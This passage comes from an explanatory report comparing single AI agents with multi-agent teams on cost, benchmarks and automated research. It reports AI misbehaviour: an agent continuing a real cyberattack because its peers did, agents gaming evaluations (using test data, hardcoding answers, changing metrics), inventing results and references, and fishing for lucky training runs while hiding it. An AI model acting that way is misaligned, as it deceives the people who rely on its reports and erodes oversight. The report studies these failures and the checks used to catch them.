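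Bad conduct may also spread, because an agent can treat what its peers do as permission. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports a case from an OpenAI talk in which an agent decided to continue a real cyberattack and cited its peers' actions as justification. The agent's stated reason doesn't prove that it would have stopped if it were working alone, but the case fits the finding that models can inherit drift from a transcript.

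Teams can also behave worse than a single agent even when no agent sets a bad example. In experiments on a simulated consultancy and software team, Anthropic found that groups of agents with different roles produced more effective but less ethical solutions than one agent. One possible reason is that each agent sees only part of a decision, so none treats the whole decision as its responsibility. In a research team, the experimenter could look at the test data to fix a bug, the analyst could accept this as normal practice, and the writer could receive only the good result.

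### What Cognition changed its mind about

In April 2026, Yan published a follow-up, "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working". Cognition summarised the new position as "a narrower class works", in which "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that one agent makes the changes while others contribute intelligence by reviewing, advising or investigating. This position keeps the earlier idea that actions carry unstated decisions.

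The advice to share everything has changed more. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* reports that Devin now hands its finished code to a reviewer that deliberately starts without Devin's context. The reviewer starts with only the changes and looks up whatever else it needs. It finds an average of two bugs per pull request, 58% of them severe. Cognition thinks the short context helps the reviewer perform better, and that not knowing the instructions lets it question an unsafe request.

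Devin then uses its fuller knowledge of the task to decide which of the reviewer's complaints to act on. This limits over-rejection, because the reviewer can't force another round, but it also means Devin can dismiss a valid complaint. The benefit of the clean context is plausible but unmeasured, because Cognition's figures don't show how many bugs a reviewer with the full trace would have found.

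Cognition also let a fast, cheap model, SWE-1.5, consult a stronger one. SWE-1.5 often failed to recognise when it needed help or what to ask. Consulting the stronger model worked better when it received the whole context rather than a selection, and when the question was broad, such as "what should I do?". The original advice to share the whole context therefore still holds for an adviser, which has to understand the work so far, though Cognition rejects it for a reviewer. Consultation worked best between two strong models that were good at different things.

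For jobs that take a week or so, a manager agent now divides the work among several Devins, each on its own virtual machine. These agents write code in parallel, so the single-writer rule presumably applies within each part rather than to the whole project. ZenML reports that Cognition still considers loosely organised swarms mostly a distraction.

Cognition has not yet worked out how to handle one agent discovering something that should change what the others are doing. Suppose an experimenter in the warm-up study finds that the training code ignores the warm-up setting on the largest models. The other experimenters need to know at once, but a subagent normally reports only when it has finished. By then, the others may have completed dozens of useless runs.

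## Which does better on the same budget?

A team may beat a single agent only because it uses more computation, which probably explains part of the 90.2% gain Anthropic reported for its research system. In later comparisons on equal budgets, the single agent usually did as well or better, except on tasks whose parts are largely independent. But which design wins can depend on whether the budget limits reasoning, reading, money or time.

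### What "the same budget" can mean

Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model writes while working towards an answer. A count of all tokens also includes those the model reads, which make up most of the total in a long run because the model rereads its whole context at every turn.

If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the context, one agent working for 200 turns reads about 40 million tokens (2,000 × 200 × 199/2). Four agents working for 50 turns each also take 200 turns and write about as much, but they read only about 10 million tokens in total because none of their contexts grows beyond 100,000 tokens. In general, dividing a fixed number of turns equally among *m* agents divides the total number of tokens read by about *m*.

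Those totals leave out caching and handoffs. At the prices quoted earlier, $3 per million new tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones, the single agent's reading costs about $13 and the team's about $4, so caching narrows the gap slightly. If each of the four agents also needs a 5,000-token brief, the team reads another million tokens.

The next table shows how many turns the team can take on the same budget as the single agent's 200-turn run, if the four agents work in parallel and every turn takes equally long.

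| Budget that both designs share | Turns per team member | Turns for the whole team |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 50 | 200 |
| Money spent on reading | 96 | 384 |
| Tokens read | 100 | 400 |
| Elapsed time | 200 | 800 |

If half the team's turns go to messages and duplicated work, the team gets 100 useful turns when reasoning is equal, 200 when reading is equal and 400 when time is equal. That makes it worse than the single agent on the first budget, level with it on the second and better on the third.

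The team reads fewer tokens because its contexts stay short, but a single agent can keep its context short too. If it compacts its context every 50 turns and carries forward a 10,000-token summary, it reads about 11 million tokens, almost as few as the team. Real teams may also take many more turns than a single agent, which can cancel out the reduction in reading.

### Six kinds of task on equal reasoning

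*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tested nine models, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as single agents and as four kinds of team, with the same tools, prompts and reasoning budget. In the first kind of team, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, an orchestrator directed subagents. In the third, peers debated until they agreed. The fourth was a hybrid in which an orchestrator directed subagents who could also message one another.

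An early version covered 180 configurations, each a combination of model, design and benchmark. The current version covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The table shows relative changes, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% appears as +80.8%.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent's success rate | Highest reported change with a team | Lowest reported change with a team |
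|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (orchestrator) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information in web pages | 31.8% | +9.2% (peers) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (peers) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (orchestrator) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
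| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average change across all six benchmarks and all four kinds of team was −0.3%, but the results included a large gain and a large loss.

Records of the runs help explain both results. To make a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A team with an orchestrator assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate subagents, although only the crafting subagent had anything useful to do. In the financial tasks, a single agent searched for news about a merger, then for company filings, and had no capacity left to search more widely. In the team, one subagent covered news and regulation, another covered filings and a third covered the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

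The financial result is the best evidence that dividing work can help even without extra reasoning, but the budgets may not have been quite equal. Kim and colleagues matched the designs at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but also report that the orchestrator's team had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the single agent. The team must have used about three times as many tokens by that count, because the two had nearly the same average success rate on the four benchmarks behind those figures.

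If 4,800 tokens was the true limit, the single agent had about 670 reasoning tokens for each of its 7.2 turns on average, while the orchestrator's team had about 170 for each of its 27.7. A planning task requires an agent to keep track of many constraints at once, and Kim and colleagues think the teams used up their budget on this before they could communicate usefully. These budgets are very small compared with those of a research project, where each agent can have millions of tokens.

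### Predicting when a team will help

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results to predict which design would do best. The most reliable predictor of a configuration's success was how well a single agent already did on the task. In the model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when *P* is about 0.17, which is a success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, the model predicts that adding agents will make results worse.

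This threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But its exact position is uncertain, because the 0.040 estimate is not distinguishable from zero, and the −0.236 estimate is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. The published abstract describes the threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

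How well a task divides seems to matter at least as much as how much room there is for improvement. Single agents scored about 35% on both Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, but the orchestrator's team scored 80.8% higher than that on Finance Agent and 19.2% lower on Terminal-Bench, so a low single-agent score isn't enough to make a team worthwhile.

The full model picks the best of the five designs in 87% of new configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a model based only on the language model's capability. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a Google summary of the earlier version, calls these "unseen task configurations", but they are new combinations on benchmarks already included in the model's data. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the model predicted success rates on it poorly, so the 87% doesn't show that it could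 choose a design for a new kind of work, such as running experiments.

### How errors spread in different teams

Kim and Liu also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with an orchestrator. In the current version of the paper, these figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the run records, so they don't mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. Peers scored 7.8 on this measure and hybrid teams 5.1.

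Comparing failure rates gives a much smaller difference. Averaged over the first four benchmarks, independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For all teams, the ratio was about 1.1 to 1.3. The larger error measure also had no significant effect on success by itself in a statistical model that controlled for the other differences between the teams.

The ranking is still plausible, since nobody compares the independent agents' answers, while an orchestrator can notice when two subagents disagree. Agents on their own left out a fact they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for an orchestrator's team. Adding more channels of communication led to more misunderstood messages and conflicts over who should do what, which affected 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams and 1.8% in teams with just an orchestrator.

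### Why a message cannot add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as a team. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the message that one team member writes from *C* for the next, which has to answer from *M* alone.

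Suppose that it has some method of getting from *M* to an answer, and that this method is right 70% of the time. A single agent that has *C* could write the same message to itself and apply the same method, and it would also be right 70% of the time. It can therefore match anything the team achieves, and it may do better by using details the message left out. If *P*ₑ is the lowest error rate that any method could reach from the given information, then

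*P*ₑ(*C*) ≤ *P*ₑ(*M*)

This follows the same logic as the data-processing inequality in information theory, *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing a text can make its information easier to use but can't add any. An analyst that receives only "500 steps" can't work out what fraction of training that was, however long it thinks.

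The argument assumes that the single agent uses its whole context as well as possible. Real models don't, so Tran and Kiela introduce *C̃*, the part of the context that the agent effectively uses. Both *C̃* and *M* contain at most as much information about the answer as *C*, but the inequality doesn't determine which contains more. If the full context holds 1 bit of relevant information, an overloaded agent might use 0.6 bits while a good summary preserves 0.8, which would give the team the advantage.

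The argument also depends on *M* coming from *C*. A subagent that searches the web can report on documents the single agent has never read. The argument then applies only if the single agent could have read them too, and on a limited budget it might not have been able to. It therefore largely doesn't apply to Anthropic's question about the board members of many companies.

### Equal thinking budgets in practice

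Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions from the FRAMES and MuSiQue collections that require linking several facts. They used two open models, Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The models had no tools, so every design started with the same information. The researchers limited the tokens used for thinking and divided a team's limit among its members.

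The sequential team was the closest equivalent to a single agent. A planner broke the question into steps, a series of agents worked through them, and another agent wrote the final answer. In the debate team, two agents answered separately and criticised each other before a third gave the final answer. The role team had two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. The table shows average accuracy over all four models and both sets of questions.

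| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team | Role team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

With 100 tokens, the models could hardly reason, so the teams' lead at that budget is weak evidence about how well they reason. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average, but at the largest budgets its lead over the debate and role teams almost vanished, and only the sequential team was still clearly behind. There were exceptions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, for example, the debate team answered 47.0% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 41.9% for the ordinary single agent and 45.5% for a single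 agent told to examine possible interpretations before answering.

The budgets were upper limits, and the designs didn't always use all the tokens allowed. On MuSiQue, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically produced 200 to 300 tokens of visible thought as a single agent and about 500 as a sequential team. The single agent still did better, so the team would probably have looked worse in this case if both had used the same number of tokens.

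Tran and Kiela also compared the visible reasoning of the two designs on these questions. The sequential team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. This helped on 72 questions that only the team answered correctly, but only the single agent was correct on another 124. On 23 of those 124, the team found the right answer while reasoning but didn't give it in the final response. Laban and colleagues found that conversations go wrong when a model settles on an answer too early. A team that explores more widely can avoid that mistake, but it has more candidates to choose between and more handoffs at which to drop the right one.

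### When damaged context favours a team

Tran and Kiela tested whether a team would do better when a model uses its context poorly. They limited Qwen3-30B to 1,000 thinking tokens and damaged the text it was given in four ways: deleting words, replacing them with a mask symbol, replacing them with random words, or adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics.

The single agent did better whenever the damage to the text was mild. When 70% of the tokens were masked or replaced, the sequential team did better, most clearly when the replacements were random words. The single agent was still slightly ahead when 70% of the tokens were deleted, and it was ahead with every number of irrelevant sentences tested.

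This supports the idea that a team can catch up, but it did so under extreme conditions. A long-running agent's context is mostly intact text that is no longer relevant, which is more like the added sentences than the random words. The test was also short, so it doesn't show what happens after hundreds of thousands of tokens of old tool results. The test is more relevant to an agent whose context has accumulated false statements, such as wrong interim conclusions, because these mislead as well as distract.

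### Batches of unrelated tasks

The case for a team is clearest when the work consists of separate tasks. Suppose a hospital has 80 unrelated jobs, such as finding information in one patient's record and calculating another patient's dose. A single agent would work through all of them in one growing context, while a team could give each job to its own worker.

The data-processing argument doesn't count against a team here. If a patient's dose doesn't depend on other patients' records, that patient's part of the context contains everything relevant to the dose. A worker that sees only this part loses no useful information and has 79 fewer tasks to confuse with its own. In a research project, though, the analyst often needs a detail from the experiments that nobody knew would matter.

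Separate contexts also reduce how much the agents have to read. If one agent does 80 equally long tasks in a single growing context, it reads about 80 times as much as it would if each task had its own context. A team should therefore cost less as well on such work.

However, this comparison is mainly between one shared context and many separate ones. A simple script could avoid the same interference by restarting a single agent with a fresh context for each task, although running the tasks one after another would take longer.

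### Equal time and Amdahl's law

Elapsed time is the budget on which a team ought to do best, because its members can work simultaneously. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, applied a rule from computing called Amdahl's law to predict how much time a team can save. If a fraction *p* of the work can proceed in parallel and *s* agents share it equally, the speed-up is

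*S* = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Adding agents doesn't shorten the work that must be done in order. If half the work can be done in parallel, even an unlimited number of agents can at most double the speed.

Suppose a team doing the warm-up study can split up the 60 turns of reading and the 180 turns of experiments, but has to do the other 110 turns in sequence. About 69% of the work (240 of 350 turns) can then run in parallel. Five agents would finish in the time of 158 turns, with 48 for the shared work and 110 for the rest, which is a speed-up of 2.2. No team could achieve a speed-up of more than 3.2 (350/110). The real gain would probably be smaller, because much of the experiment time is spent waiting for models to train, and a single agent can also start many training runs at once.

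Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law with teams of up to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had 20 small programming jobs, such as writing functions for a mathematics library. In the most parallel version, 18 of the jobs were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each depended on the one before, and in the most sequential version, 16 depended on one another. Under the law, five agents could achieve speed-ups of at most about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 respectively.

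When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, the results followed the predicted order. In the most parallel version, teams were typically 2.2 times as fast as a single agent. That was significantly below the limit overall, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone did not fall significantly short. On sequential work, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast.

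Amdahl's law leaves out the time agents spend coordinating, which mattered when they had to divide the jobs among themselves. Their median speed-up was 0.88, meaning a typical self-organising team took longer than one agent, compared with 1.36 when the researchers assigned the jobs in advance. The self-organising agents edited the same file at the same time, rewrote one another's work and started jobs before the ones they depended on were ready. Their code failed a median of 19 tests during the work, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs.

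Self-organisation did have one advantage, which was that fast agents could pick up unfinished work instead of waiting for slow ones. This cut the typical delay caused by the slowest agent from 2.6 seconds to 1.4. It could help more in a research project, where one training run might take hours longer than the rest.

### What a team costs with current models

Users normally budget in money, which they can spend on things other than a team. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents using the same model and reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 built 50 web applications from written specifications. In the teams, each lead agent had up to five subagents working at once. Other agents then tested every application by clicking through it. The budgets were not equal, so the test shows what a team costs and what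 else the money could buy.

| Model and effort | Design | Score | Mean cost per application | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Single agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Single agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Single agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min |
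| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Single agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

In Vals AI's tests, teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only one of the four score differences was statistically significant: using a team raised GPT-6 Sol's score at medium effort by 7.3 points. That gain goes against the 45% threshold, since the single agent already scored 77.6%. However, Kim and colleagues tried to keep budgets equal, while Vals AI did not.

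Even that gain may be no larger than what a single agent would get from spending the same money on extra thinking. A straight line between GPT-6 Sol's two single-agent results gives 83.5% at the team's price of $3.07, 1.4 points below the team's score. This estimate is rough, and because extra effort usually brings diminishing returns, a single agent at an intermediate effort setting might score above the line. At the top end, changing the model would also help more than adding agents. One Claude Opus 5.5 agent at medium effort cost less than half as much as GPT-6 Sol's team at maximum effort and scored about a point higher, though that difference is small for a test that ran each setup only once.

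Dividing the work doesn't always reduce reading. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5.5's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application and its lead agent read 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent. The team read more because the lead sent out builders and testers in successive waves, and each had to keep the specification and its own work in context. Working in waves also made the team slower. GPT-6 Sol's lead instead split the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself, which saved time at both effort settings.

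A smaller team can be cheaper without being better value. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a two-agent team, in which a planner explored the system and wrote a plan for the second agent to carry out. Both designs worked through a command line on 729 tasks across three business platforms.

| Model | Single agent | Planner and executor |
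|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% at $0.56 per task | 74.8% at $0.80 per task |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% at $1.22 per task | 78.8% at $1.41 per task |

With the weaker model, the planner raised costs by 43% for a gain of 2.1 points, and a gain that small could be chance in a single run of this size. The gain was larger, 6.8 points, on ERPNext, a platform for managing a company's accounts and stock. Thirteen of the 24 ERPNext tasks that only the pair completed were labelled hard, which usually meant they required creating several linked records. The planner often looked up what a field meant before the executor had to fill it in. With Claude Opus 4.6, the overall benefit disappeared, and Bechard and colleagues conclude that the planner mainly compensates for a weaker model's difficulty with complex tasks.

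Most of these tasks took only a few calls to the platform, so there was little work to divide. Better tools improved results at much lower cost. With one general tool for sending requests to the platform instead of the command line, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 79.2% of the tasks at $0.25 each, less than a third of the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.6's planner and executor.

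## Which does better at research with several phases?

A research project includes some work that is easy to divide, such as reading many papers, and some that is not, such as deciding what the results mean together. The closest comparisons of single agents and teams on such projects either test one phase or compare complete systems whose costs differ about a hundredfold. In the single-phase tests, teams made more improvements and finished more tasks, but they also used more computation. When the systems wrote complete papers, the best single agent scored higher than an expensive team, though none of the single agents' papers was good enough for a leading conference.

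### Improving a training script

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested the experimental phase by having agents improve a program that trains a small language model. The test is based on autoresearch, a project by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits the program, trains the model for a fixed time, and keeps the edit only if the model gets better at predicting validation text. Each training run in the study had a limit of 300 or 600 seconds on one graphics processor.

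The single agent proposed one edit per round. In the subagent design, three workers each proposed an edit without seeing the others' edits, and the harness trained each version. If more than one beat the current program, a coordinator merged the successful edits into a fourth version, which the harness kept only if it beat the best worker's version. In the relay, specialists in architecture, optimisation and efficiency took turns editing the same copy of the program, twice each. The harness trained the result only after all six turns, and an engineer agent tried to repair it if it crashed. All three designs kept a shared file of what had worked and what had failed.

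Over 50 rounds with 300-second jobs, the subagents made seven improvements and the relay made three. The single agent improved the program at first, then stalled.

Comparing the designs by rounds favours the subagents, because they could run up to four training jobs per round and the single agent only one. The jobs ran one after another on the same processor, so in 50 rounds the subagents could run 200 jobs over 16.7 hours, while the single agent could run 50 over 4.2 hours. The subagents' seven improvements would then be 3.5 per hundred jobs, and the relay's three improvements in 50 jobs would be 6 per hundred. The true rates depend on how many edits failed before training and how often the relay needed a second job after a repair, but the subagents' lead could disappear if all the designs had the same training time.

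The harness also accepted any improvement on the validation text, however small, after a single training run. So a design that makes 200 attempts is more likely to get a few lucky results than one that makes 50.

The relay's edits were more varied than the subagents'. One edit changed the model's attention pattern, its learning-rate schedule and the size of an embedding table. The subagents kept returning to one idea, shrinking part of each layer step by step from 4 times the model's width to 0.75 times. Working separately did not lead them to different ideas, probably because all three ran the same model and read the same record of past attempts.

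But the relay's code broke more often than the subagents'. Each specialist edited code that others had just changed, which led to missing imports and parts whose dimensions no longer matched. Shen and colleagues conclude that subagents suit a broad search for simple changes, while a relay has more potential for complex ones. Their claim about the relay is still mostly a prediction, since its more ambitious edits produced fewer improvements in the 300-second test. They used GLM-4.6V and GLM-4.7, which are well behind current frontier models, and report no repeat runs.

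### Finishing an analysis

For the analysis phase, *ST-Bench* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides 100 tasks, adapted mostly from published studies of rivers, crops and methane from wetlands. One task is to build three kinds of model that predict river flow in ten basins, measure how well they fit, and check whether the same model does best in every basin. Each task has about 20 versions that use different parts of the data.

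The teams came from five methods that automatically generate a workflow of agents. Cheng and colleagues trained each method both on one task at a time and on a whole category of tasks, which gave ten configurations. They tested all ten on 492 new versions of the tasks. GPT-5 alone scored 11.0 out of 100. The teams also ran on GPT-5, and nine of the ten configurations scored higher, with the best reaching 32.0.

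The score for a task is the share of versions for which the system returns usable numbers, multiplied by the share of those numbers that meet their targets. If a system returns usable numbers for one version in five and half of those numbers meet their targets, it scores 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If it returns them for three versions in five and half still meet their targets, its score triples to 30%, even though the finished work is no better.

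When a system produced usable numbers, typically 50% to 58% of them met their targets, and the strongest teams did about as well on this measure as GPT-5 alone. The teams differed mainly in how often they managed to load the data, run the analysis and report a result at all, so Cheng and colleagues call the improvement a gain in coverage. The team with the best coverage returned usable numbers for only 38.2% of the test versions.

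The comparison is less informative about long-running agents, because GPT-5 had to answer in one turn. An agent working in a loop could read the error message when its code failed and try again, which would also raise coverage. ST-Bench shows how much a trained workflow with several steps improves on a single attempt, but not how much of that improvement requires more than one agent. The teams that beat GPT-5 took about 1.85 to 4.5 times as long. One that took 1.85 times as long gained 18.4 points, which was most of what the best team gained by taking 4.5 times as long.

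The gains were largest in preparing data (35.2 points) and smallest in building models (19.0 points). These figures are somewhat too high, because Cheng and colleagues chose the best of the ten configurations for each stage after seeing the results. The pattern still fits the coverage explanation, since later steps can't run if a file won't load.

An invented number could also pass the scoring, which checks whether a reported number is plausible and meets its target. This matters because agents asked to write complete papers often invented their results.

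### Systems that write complete papers

In 2024 the company Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, an early system that covered the whole research process. It proposed ideas in three areas of machine learning, wrote and ran the code, drafted a paper and reviewed it. A second version explored many lines of experiment in parallel and produced the first entirely AI-written paper to pass peer review at a workshop.

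The first version is hard to classify as one design or the other. Shen and colleagues describe it as a single-agent pipeline, while *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a multi-agent one. Both say that its stages ran in a fixed order. Such stages count as one agent if "agent" means the model, but as several if it means the separate prompts and contexts.

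FARS, a later system from the company Analemma, is clearly a role pipeline, with separate agents for ideas, planning, experiments and writing. According to Shen and colleagues, it produced 166 papers in 417 hours, used 21.6 billion tokens and cost $186,000. That is one paper every two and a half hours, at about 130 million tokens and $1,120 each. Zhang and colleagues give a smaller total of $104,000 for just over 100 papers, which is nearly the same price per paper.

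Zhang and colleagues compared FARS with three general coding agents that each did a whole project alone. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code on Kimi K2.5. For each project, the agent received a broad computer science topic, such as operating system design or computer vision, and short guidelines for each stage. Each agent attempted all 13 topics three times, and together they wrote 117 papers at about $9 each.

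An automatic reviewer from Stanford then scored these papers from 0 to 10, along with 102 papers by FARS and 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025. Its reviews don't include a decision to accept or reject, so Zhang and colleagues read each one and judged whether it amounted to a recommendation to accept.

| Source of the papers | Papers | Average score | Reviews that favoured acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
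| Humans, accepted by ICLR | 100 | 5.59 | 76% |
| Humans, rejected by ICLR | 100 | 5.34 | 52% |
| Claude Code | 39 | 5.45 | 41% |
| FARS | 102 | 5.06 | 22% |
| Codex | 39 | 4.93 | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 39 | 4.24 | 5% |

Claude Code did better than FARS at less than a hundredth of the cost, and Codex did almost as well. This is evidence that writing a presentable paper doesn't require a team of specialists. It doesn't show that a single agent is the better design, because the systems may have used models of different strength and did not work from the same assignments. Average scores among the single agents varied by 1.2 points, three times the gap between Claude Code and FARS.

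The automatic reviewer also judges papers poorly. Human reviewers scored the accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones, but the automatic reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. It read only the manuscript, so it could not check whether the experiments had taken place.

### The files behind the papers

Zhang and colleagues therefore had all three coding agents review each of the 117 papers again, this time with read-only access to the code, logs and results. The average score fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. Two of the researchers also inspected every paper and concluded that none was good enough for a leading conference.

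| Problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper contradicts its own results or code | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Kimi Code planned the most experiments, 13.2 per project on average, but spent the least time, 4.1 hours. It reported results for some comparisons it had never run. Codex planned only 5.7 experiments and often described its papers as pilot studies. It therefore had less reason to invent results, but it also had less evidence. Claude Code planned 10.6 and worked for 13 hours.

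When an agent departed from its plan, it had usually left out a promised comparison or test. Some of these cases may be goal drift, but an agent can also leave out a test because the experiment failed or time ran out. Zhang and colleagues did not separate these causes, but they reran eight of the topics with Codex on faster processors. Its average score with access to the files fell from 4.51 to 4.26, so a shortage of computing power was probably not the main problem.

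This second test didn't include FARS. The only reviewer that scored both FARS and the single agents never saw any files, so the study can't show whether a team with separate experiment and writing agents reports its results more honestly. A separate writing agent could make it harder to invent results if it accepts only numbers that it can find in the files, but it could also make errors harder to notice if it receives only a summary.

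### Twelve hours on a scientific benchmark

Single agents have done better when judged by a clear measure of success instead of a paper. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks and asked the agents to improve them. The tasks ranged from finding dead trees in images to estimating the flow of power through an electricity grid. Each agent had eight powerful processors, 12 hours and no human help.

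On every benchmark, at least one agent improved on the published result. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average improvement, 10.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (9.6%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (6.8%) and Codex with GPT-5.4 (4.4%). More than half of Opus's total improvement came from two benchmarks, and its median was 5.6%. Nearly all the gains came from routine engineering, such as adjusting the learning rate, enlarging the model or replacing it with a better-known one.

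These results depended on strict controls. In a pilot study that used the original research code, the agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks. Some reported only the favourable part of the test set, used test data to choose a model, changed the measure of success, or wrote the answers directly into the program. For the main study, Zhong and colleagues withheld the test data, had a second agent do the final scoring, and had a third look for cheating. The third agent found none, nor did further checks by other models and by people. Single agents therefore produced the improvements, but the researchers needed separate agents to make the scores trustworthy.

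The agents also tended to try varied ideas early on, then spend the remaining hours tuning whatever had worked first. This resembles subgoal dominance, because each adjustment serves the task but the agent stops looking for anything better. The three subagents that kept shrinking the same part of the model had the same problem, so adding agents doesn't necessarily solve it.

Zhong and colleagues tried to correct this with three sets of instructions for the agent. The first was to read widely and propose bold ideas at the start, the second covered how to manage experiments efficiently, and the third was an hourly checklist with questions such as "Am I designing creative experiments, or just tweaking hyperparameters?" With all three, the average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Opus and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex.

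Opus improved on 18 of the 20 benchmarks. Codex's gains and losses nearly cancel out on 17 benchmarks, so its overall increase comes from the other three. The hourly checklist is a fixed-interval reminder, so these results are some of the best evidence that reminders can help a long research run. But the agents received all three sets of instructions together, and the advice on finding ideas could explain much of the gain.

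### The level of current models

Those agents ran on models from early 2026. Newer models are much stronger, but tests by the research organisation Epoch AI found similar weaknesses. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had not seen. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% when adjusted for its extra training time.

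Both agents also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its paper mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. An agent that does this in the warm-up study could find an effect where there is none, because each configuration has only five runs and the agent could replace an unwelcome one with a sixth or seventh.

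Another Epoch AI test, covering a wider range of work, gave six models 11 tasks based on the organisation's own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. These models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into workable experiments.

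A partly correct project may still be unusable. For example, in a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output token limit so low that the models it was testing gave no answer in 22% of runs. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

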